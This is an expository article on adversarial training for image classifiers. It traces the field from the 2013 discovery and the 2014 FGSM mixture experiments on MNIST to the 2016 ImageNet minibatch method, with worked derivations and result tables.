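# Adversarial training from FGSM mixtures to the min-max formulation of Madry et al.

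## What adversarial examples are and how resistance to them is measured

Adversarial training is a way of making a neural network harder to fool. During training, a program slightly alters the images to push the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns the correct answer on the altered images. Researchers have worked on the method since 2013, mostly with image classifiers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, call it the notable exception among defences that rest on tests rather than proof, because later attacks have broken the others.

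An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is the original, and the other has a small, precisely computed perturbation that makes the paper's network classify it as a yield sign.

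### One loss, two gradients

An image classifier takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. Training uses a single number, the loss L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong that answer is. Here y is the correct label and θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

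A gradient is a list of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as one quantity grows and the others stay put. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them a small step η downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

An attacker does the reverse. He leaves θ alone, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and moves the image uphill. For a small perturbation δ,

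$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The input gradient has one entry per pixel (three per pixel in a colour image). If a pixel's entry is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the loss by only about 0.005. But the attacker can change every pixel at once, each in the direction that raises the loss. In an image of 784 pixels with entries of that magnitude, the loss rises by about 3.9, enough to reduce the probability on the correct label from 0.9 to below 0.02. The approximation holds only close to the original image, so the real gain may differ, but it shows why an imperceptible change can have a large effect.

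Backpropagation, which already supplies the gradient for training, also computes the input gradient efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one such gradient per image.

### The discovery in 2013

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They searched with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. This method is thorough but slow. Each image needs its own optimization, and in practice several, because the attacker must also find the right balance between keeping the change small and getting the wrong label.

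Goodfellow and colleagues recount that the search worked reliably and that, on some datasets, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image also often fooled other networks, including ones with a different architecture or ones trained on a different part of the data. This was more surprising, because adversarial examples should not transfer between networks if they are accidents of one network's training.

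Szegedy's group also trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, the first adversarial training of this kind. It regularized the network somewhat, meaning that the network fitted the peculiarities of its training set less closely. They did not show that it improved on dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, on a leading benchmark. This was partly because the method required so much computation. Once training has changed the parameters, old adversarial examples may no longer fool the network, so the training procedure has to generate new ones. With L-BFGS, that meant solving a constrained optimization problem for every image inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues say this amount of computation made the procedure impractical at the time.

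### What the attacker may change, and what he knows

No classifier resists an attacker who may replace the whole image. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. They argue that without a threat model, a defence often makes no falsifiable claim.

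Most work on adversarial training limits the attacker by the largest change to any single pixel:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The images that satisfy this limit form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, which is geometrically a box. If ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, a pixel with brightness 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and one with brightness 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since brightness cannot go below zero. In a colour image, the limit applies to the red, green and blue values separately. On a 0 to 1 scale, the same ε is 8/255, or about 0.031.

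How large an ε makes sense depends on the images, and three collections recur in this literature:

- MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels in size.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels.
- ImageNet holds over a million photographs, and its usual version sorts them into 1,000 classes.

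On MNIST, researchers often allow ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 77 on a 0 to 255 scale. Changes that large would badly distort a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues justify large limits on MNIST by noting that each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit.

The ℓ∞ limit is used for convenience, and a real attacker can exceed it by adding a sticker or rotating the camera. Carlini and colleagues call such norm constraints highly limited as a model of real threats. They still defend the ℓ∞ limit because a network that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to those attacks.

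A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its input gradients. Carlini and colleagues treat white-box access as the proper default, following the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can still mount a transfer attack by computing adversarial examples on another model and trying them on the target. This relies on the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another.

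Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that a transfer attack needs only a small initial set of images and the ability to query the target model for labels. They had the target label the images and trained a substitute network on the results. They then used the substitute's gradients to generate new images in the directions where its output changed most, had the target label those too, and repeated the cycle. FGSM on the finished substitute produced images that a commercial classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the time. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, still has separate sections on white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

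### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified ε. The two can differ greatly. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST without adversarial images, then used full knowledge of its parameters to attack it with FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small gradient steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

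| Accuracy (%), with ε on a 0 to 1 scale | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.63 | 95.03 | 84.62 | 60.20 | 1.72 |
| PGD | 98.63 | 93.90 | 75.14 | 32.47 | 0.41 |

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. At ε = 0.15, the same network has a robust accuracy of 60% under one attack and 32% under another.

### Why a measured figure is only an upper bound

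True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Nobody can check every perturbation, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and the corners of its ball alone number 2 to the power 3,072. An attack therefore tries only a few promising points. Any misclassified point it finds proves that the network fails on that image, but a better search might find one that the attack missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true figure.

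Even the PGD row in the experiment by Hummel and colleagues probably overstates the network's robustness. Their attack took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.2, while the ball at ε = 0.15 is 0.3 wide. An attack with more steps might well lower the 32%.

Running several attacks tightens the upper bound, provided the tester combines the results image by image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. If 60 images out of 100 survive one attack and 58 survive another, perhaps only 50 survive both, and 50 is the number to report. Mathematical proof can give a lower bound by establishing that no adversarial example exists within ε of any image in a given set.

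The gap between a measured figure and the truth can be enormous. Zhang and colleagues examined a defence that adds random noise to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Their CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 88.9%. Under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that serves as the standard test, it kept 61.8% at ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. They then fitted the attack to the defence:

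- PGD with 500 steps brought the figure down to 54.0%.
- Computing the perturbations on a copy of the model with a simpler rule for combining the layers, and transferring them to the real one, brought it to 32.6%.
- Averaging each gradient over many draws of the random noise brought it to 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss brought it to 11.3%.

The network and the ball stayed the same throughout. The test covered only 100 images, and repeated runs differed by two or three points, which is too little to explain a fall of 50 points. An attack adapted to a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack, and Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations without one to be of very limited use.

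Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every perturbation used lies inside the ε-ball. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues violated this condition because a bug let perturbations grow well beyond ε, and they had to correct their results.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients stop pointing to adversarial examples that still exist. Along a line from the original image to the edge of the ball, the loss of an ordinary network rises from the start, so an attacker can follow the slope to high loss. In a masked network, the loss can be flat around the original image and then rise sharply halfway out. The attacker then measures a slope of zero at the original image and gets no direction, although every image beyond the rise still fools the network.

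Masking can come from a spiky loss surface as well as a flat one, as in the noisy defence that Zhang and colleagues broke, where following the local slope did not help the attacker. Masking can also arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports networks trained on voting data whose output was often exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The limited precision of computer arithmetic then produced gradients of zero, and the networks appeared robust until a modified loss function restored usable gradients.

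Adversarial training can encourage gradient masking, because it trains a network to have a low loss on attacked images, and masking the gradient lowers that loss just as real robustness does. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe the loss under a particular attack as a surrogate for the true worst case, and warn that a model may improve on the surrogate without improving on the worst case. They used attacks that need no gradients to reduce the accuracy of several defences of the time to near zero.

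Comparing attacks can reveal gradient masking. A white-box attack uses more information than a transfer attack, so it should succeed more often, and many small steps should work better than one large step. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check both, and to check that the attack always succeeds when ε is large enough. Papernot and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network failed the transfer check. They had trained it on FGSM images with ε = 0.15, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and attacked it with ε = 0.3. The network misclassified 10.12% of FGSM images made with its own gradients and 38.54% of those made with a substitute model's. When they trained with ε = 0.3 instead, the rates at the same attack strength fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, and they concluded that training against larger perturbations stops the transfer attack. Both of their attacks took a single gradient step,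 so the low rates don't show how well that second network would have resisted an iterative attack.

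## Training on a mixture of clean and one-step adversarial images, MNIST 2014

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow L-BFGS search for adversarial images with a single step computed from one gradient. This was fast enough to generate a new adversarial version of each image every time it came up in training, and they used it to train a digit classifier on an even mixture of clean and adversarial images.

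### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

The attacker wants the perturbation inside the ℓ∞ ball that raises the loss the most. Finding it exactly is hard, because the loss of a deep network is a complicated function of the image. FGSM uses the linear approximation of the loss at the original image instead. Write g for the input gradient. The clean loss does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to solve

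$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i$$

Each term of the sum involves one pixel, and the limit also applies to each pixel separately, so he can choose the best change pixel by pixel. It is +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where the slope is negative:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack changes a pixel with a tiny slope as much as one with a steep slope. Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this as one case of a general rule. If the attacker must instead keep the Euclidean length of δ below ε, the best step is in the direction of the gradient, and the predicted gain is ε times the gradient's length.

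On MNIST, a softmax classifier (a linear model with one score per class) misclassified 99.9% of FGSM images made with ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Earlier explanations were based on extreme nonlinearity, which was thought to scatter pockets of wrong answers through image space, each too small for any test image to fall inside.

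Take a single unit that computes the weighted sum w·x of n pixels. A perturbation changes the sum by w·δ, and the largest change within the ball comes from δ = ε sign(w). If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the sum grows by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \, m \, n$$

With ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, an average weight magnitude of m = 0.1, and the n = 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the weighted sum changes by εmn = 19.6. No pixel changes by more than 0.25, but every change pushes the sum in the same direction. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the sum would typically change by about εm√n, or 0.7.

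Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so an attack made for linear models should work on networks too. The success of FGSM was one piece of evidence for this. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots a maxout network's class scores as an image moves along the FGSM direction. The scores change in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of input space.

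Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, the same direction should fool them all. The group made adversarial images on a maxout network and tested them on two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near particular points in image space. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. This difference is consistent with the hypothesis, though the group acknowledged that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

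### Logistic regression, where FGSM is exact

Logistic regression separates two classes, with y equal to 1 or −1, by computing w·x + b and turning it into a probability. Its loss is

$$L = \zeta\big(-y(w \cdot x + b)\big), \qquad \zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$$

The quantity y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. Since the loss always rises as the margin falls, the attacker needs only to lower the margin as far as he can. The margin is linear in x, so FGSM finds the true worst case without any approximation. The best perturbation is −εy sign(w), and it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on worst-case images therefore means minimizing the average of

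$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

The formula printed in the 2014 paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only when y = 1. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same simplification for attackers with other limits, where the worst case is again the margin minus ε times some norm of the weights.

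Suppose a model has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and bias b = 0, and an image with y = 1 has pixel values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. The margin is 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the loss is 0.40. The absolute weights sum to 3.5, so with ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, an attacker can lower the margin by 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875 by changing the pixels to 0.35, 0.95 and 0.15. The margin falls to −0.175, the loss rises to 0.78, and the model misclassifies the image.

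The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles an L1 weight penalty, a common regularizer that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here the term is inside ζ, so its effect on the loss can shrink as the margin grows. If b were 9.3 instead of 0, the clean margin would be 10, and the attack would raise the loss by less than 0.0001. An L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.25 would still add 0.875. Adversarial training therefore stops shrinking the weights once the model classifies the training images with a wide margin. If a model cannot reach such margins, the term continues to affect the loss and makes the fit worse.

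An L1 penalty also overestimates what an attacker can do to a classifier with many classes, since one perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weights at once. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results training a maxout network on adversarial images with ε = 0.25. When they instead used an L1 penalty on its first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let it train but gave no benefit.

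### The mixed objective and one training step

For deep networks, they averaged the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha \, L(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha) \, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

They set α to 0.5, which was their first guess, and did not try other values. The three-weight model above can show one training step, with a step size η of 1:

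1. The program computes the input gradient on the clean image. Its signs are minus, plus and minus.
2. It moves each pixel by 0.25 in those directions, which gives the attacked image 0.35, 0.95 and 0.15.
3. It holds the attacked image fixed and computes the gradient of the averaged loss with respect to the weights and b.
4. It moves the parameters downhill. The weights become about 2.19, −0.63 and 0.61, and b becomes 0.44.

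The clean margin rises from 0.7 to 1.56. The margin under a new attack rises from −0.175 to 0.70, so the model now classifies the attacked image correctly.

Each training step computes a new adversarial image from the current parameters, since the previous update may have changed the signs of the input gradient. One backward pass on the clean image gives the gradients for both the input and the parameters. The adversarial image needs a second pass, so a step takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

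The parameter gradient in the third step does not account for how the attacker will react to an update, because the adversarial image depends on the parameters only through the sign function, whose slope is zero wherever it exists. In the example, the second weight moved from −1 to −0.63. If it later crosses zero, the attacker will reverse his change to the second pixel, and no earlier gradient will have reflected this. The group also tried smooth attacks, such as adding a multiple of the gradient itself, which let training take the reaction into account. These regularized the network much less, perhaps because the resulting images were easier to classify.

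Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show what the mixture does when ε is small. The loss on the attacked image is then about the clean loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, so the average of the two is

$$\tilde{L} \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \, \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

Training on the mixture penalizes steep slopes in the loss around the training images. When ε is large, FGSM's linear approximation of the loss can fail, and the network can then also lower its loss on FGSM images by masking its gradient.

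### What happened to the maxout network

The group trained maxout networks on MNIST with dropout and tested them with FGSM at ε = 0.25, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale. As controls, they trained networks on images with random noise, either randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel or changing each pixel by an amount drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

| Training images | Error on FGSM images (%) | Average confidence on mistakes (%) |
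|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Random +ε or −ε | 86.2 | 97.3 |
| Random between −ε and ε | 90.4 | 97.8 |
| Clean and FGSM mixture | 17.9 | 81.4 |

The controls separate the effect of the attack from the effect of merely altering the images. Random noise barely helped, even though it changed the images as much as the attack did, or nearly as much. The noise's effects on a weighted sum mostly cancel, so it rarely produces an image that is hard to classify, whereas FGSM finds such images directly. The network trained on the mixture was still confident when it failed, so a user could not rely on low confidence to detect an attack.

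The error on clean test images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84% in a first experiment. That is only ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images, which could be due to chance. The group then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%.

They also changed the stopping rule. Training usually ends once the error on held-out clean images stops falling, but that error had nearly leveled off while the error on held-out adversarial images had not. They used the adversarial error to choose the length of training, then retrained on all 60,000 images. Four runs ended with a clean error of 0.77% and one with 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. This was the best result reported for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. The drop from 1.14%,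 about 36 fewer mistakes, is better evidence of regularization than the first experiment gave, even though the stopping rule also changed.

Adversarial images also transferred between the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one. Images made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, and images made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. A white-box attack using the adversarially trained network's own gradients fooled it slightly less often, 17.9% of the time, which is a possible sign of gradient masking.

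The experiment therefore supports the claims that training on FGSM images regularized the network and made it resist FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues also described the procedure as minimizing the worst-case error against an adversary, but FGSM is certain to find the worst case only if the model is linear. They did not report testing the trained network against L-BFGS or any other iterative attack. In *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested an MNIST network trained on an FGSM mixture with ε = 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale. Its accuracy was 94.9% under FGSM but 6.1% under PGD, an iterative attack.

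### The dispute over linearity

The mixture works as a training method whether or not linearity causes adversarial examples, and the cause is still in dispute. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) first challenged the arithmetic behind the linear explanation. The change εmn grows with the number of pixels, but if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the sum w·x grows too and the ratio between them stays constant. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. They needed a change of roughly 0.16 per pixel at both sizes to fool it on 99% of the test digits.

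Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images that a linear model separates without having any adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The model learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change its answer only by shifting the right half past mid-grey, which a person would also notice. On MNIST, the perturbations that fool linear models are visible and look like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on ImageNet look like faint noise. Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data and tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Such a tilt barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images, so training does not correct it without regularization.

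A weaker form of the argument from dimension still holds. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that designers make initial weights smaller as the number of inputs grows, typically about 1/√n. The change is then about ε√n, which for MNIST at ε = 0.25 is 7 rather than 19.6. Small initial weights also keep w·x at about the same size for any n, so the ratio of the change to w·x does grow in proportion to √n. They proved this for most common architectures before training and observed that it persists after training but fades under strong regularization. That may reconcile the two results, since Tanay and Griffin say their linear classifiers would have made fewer errors with less regularization.

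*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) gives the linear explanation its strongest mathematical support. It considers networks with random weights and inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values. With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. One step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output, and that step shrinks as 1/√d relative to the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a broader class of networks. Both theorems concern untrained networks, so they do not show that trained networks fail for the same reason.

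Measurements on trained networks complicate the claim that networks are "too linear". Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, found that ImageNet networks respond linearly to changes in regions containing an object they recognize, but may respond nonlinearly elsewhere. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation in the perturbation ball for CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD with ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. The gap was around 10 with one or two attack steps during training and around 0.1 with four or more, so training against stronger attacks made the networks more linear.

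Qin and colleagues also proved that a perturbation can change the loss by at most the change that the gradient predicts plus this gap. A linear network is therefore robust if its slopes are shallow but not if they are steep. On this evidence, steepness describes the fault better than linearity does. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) nevertheless measures how linear a network is by its vulnerability to FGSM. This assumes that the two are linked, and steeper slopes can also make a network more vulnerable.

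Another difficulty is that PGD, an iterative attack, does much better than FGSM. In the MNIST experiment by Hummel and colleagues, it roughly halved the accuracy that FGSM left at ε = 0.15 on a 0 to 1 scale. If the loss were linear throughout the ball, FGSM would find the worst corner in one step and PGD could not improve on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise this objection in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and offer a geometric explanation instead. They estimate that the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary along only 10 to 20. Almost any image then lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, though this correlation does not establish which causes which.

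Researchers have not settled on an explanation for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, found no universally accepted hypothesis, and neither did Gorton and Lewis in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Gorton and Lewis propose keeping the idea that many small effects add up, but applying it to features instead of pixels. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the target feature.

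Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks. The perturbations found by PGD pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match was almost guaranteed because the networks were linear and PGD follows the gradient. The transfer results are stronger evidence. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

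Gorton and Lewis also trained small networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, the same weighting as in 2014, and found that this reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a larger image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network reconstructed ResNet18's internal activations from a few features at a time. The reconstruction was better for adversarially trained versions, which fits their explanation, but they could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

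## Injecting adversarial images into ImageNet minibatches, 2016

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training from MNIST digits to ImageNet photographs, using Inception v3, a deep convolutional network. After training on one-step adversarial images, the network classified such images almost as well as clean ones, but an iterative attack still fooled it nearly every time.

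### Targeted and iterative attacks

FGSM raises the loss on the correct label and leaves open which wrong label the network will give. On ImageNet, the result may be only a confusion between two breeds of sled dog. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the same researchers proposed steering the network towards the class it considers least likely for the clean image. That class is usually very different from the true one, such as an airplane for a dog. The one-step version of this least-likely-class attack lowers the loss on the target label:

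$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big), \qquad y_{LL} = \arg\min_{y} \, p(y \mid x)$$

The attacker doesn't need the true label for this, only the network's own prediction.

They also introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps of size α and clips the image after each one:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big\}$$

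Clipping returns each pixel i to the ball and to the valid brightness range:

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'\}_i = \min\big\{255,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; x'_i\}\big\}$$

On a 0 to 255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to min(ε + 4, 1.25ε). The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) rounds this number down, which gives 2 steps for ε = 2, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues wanted enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball, but few enough to keep the computation manageable. The iterative least-likely-class attack uses the same loop but replaces y with the target label and the plus sign with a minus.

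An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. FGSM reduced the accuracy of a normally trained Inception v3 about as much at ε = 2 as at ε = 32, on a 0 to 255 scale. Accuracy fell further only at larger ε, where the noise also made the images unrecognizable to people. The iterative least-likely-class attack fooled the network on most images even at small ε.

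### The minibatch algorithm

Networks train on minibatches, small groups of images whose combined loss determines one update of the parameters. Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines in parallel, each with a minibatch of m = 32 images, and made k = 16 of the 32 adversarial:

1. Initialize the network with random parameters.
2. Read 32 clean images and their labels from the training set.
3. Compute adversarial versions of the first 16 by attacking the network as it currently stands.
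4. Put these in place of their 16 originals, alongside the 16 images that remain clean.
5. Update the parameters once on the mixed minibatch.
6. Return to step 2 until training converges, which took about 150,000 updates.

Kurakin et al. trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 updates so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Longer delays reduced accuracy under strong attacks by up to 4 percentage points.

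The 2014 procedure trained on both the clean and adversarial versions of every image, which roughly doubled the computation. The 2016 procedure uses only one version of each image. Generating the adversarial versions adds one forward and one backward pass for half the images, so each update takes about one and a half times the computation of an ordinary update.

The loss gives adversarial images a smaller weight λ:

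$$L_{\text{batch}} = \frac{1}{(m-k) + \lambda k} \left( \sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i) \right)$$

With λ = 0.3, the 16 clean images have a total weight of 16 and the 16 adversarial images have a total weight of 4.8. The adversarial images therefore account for 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight, compared with 50% in the 2014 mixture.

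They also varied k and tested each network with the one-step least-likely-class attack:

| Adversarial images out of 32 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy (%) at ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 78.3 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 78.1 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| 24 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 76.3 | 75.8 |

Beyond 16, accuracy under attack hardly changed while clean accuracy kept falling, so they settled on 16.

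For each adversarial image, Kurakin et al. drew ε from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16, on a 0 to 255 scale. About 72% of the draws are below 8. When they kept ε fixed, the network became robust only to that value. A network robust to all perturbations up to ε = 16 would also be robust at ε = 8, so training with a fixed ε must therefore have taught the network to handle one particular kind of perturbation. One-step attacks make this easy because they change nearly every pixel by exactly ε.

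Inception v3 also uses batch normalization, which the small networks of earlier adversarial training did not. During training, a batch normalization layer takes the values h of one feature across the minibatch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

$$\hat{h} = \gamma \, \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

At test time, a batch normalization layer uses running averages of the mean μ and standard deviation σ from training, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put clean and adversarial images in the same minibatch. This is probably because, with separate minibatches, the layer would normalize each kind of image with its own μ and σ during training but use the same averages for both at test time.

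### Robust to one step, not to many

The main experiment trained the network with the one-step least-likely-class attack. Kurakin and colleagues then compared it with an ordinary Inception v3 under three attacks:

| Accuracy (%), with ε on a 0 to 255 scale | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least likely, ordinary network | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
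| One-step least likely, adversarially trained | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Basic iterative, ordinary network | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Basic iterative, adversarially trained | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| Iterative least likely, ordinary network | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative least likely, adversarially trained | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. It raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack by only 0.8 points, to 1.5%. The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under the basic iterative method.

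Even without the iterative attacks, the results show that the one-step attack missed some adversarial examples. Accuracy under it rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because an attacker with the larger limit can still use every perturbation that the smaller one allows.

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, although it had improved it on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regularizer. This helps a network that overfits a small training set, but large ImageNet networks still make many errors on their training images, and regularization can increase those errors. Adding two Inception blocks reduced the drop in clean accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 percentage points.

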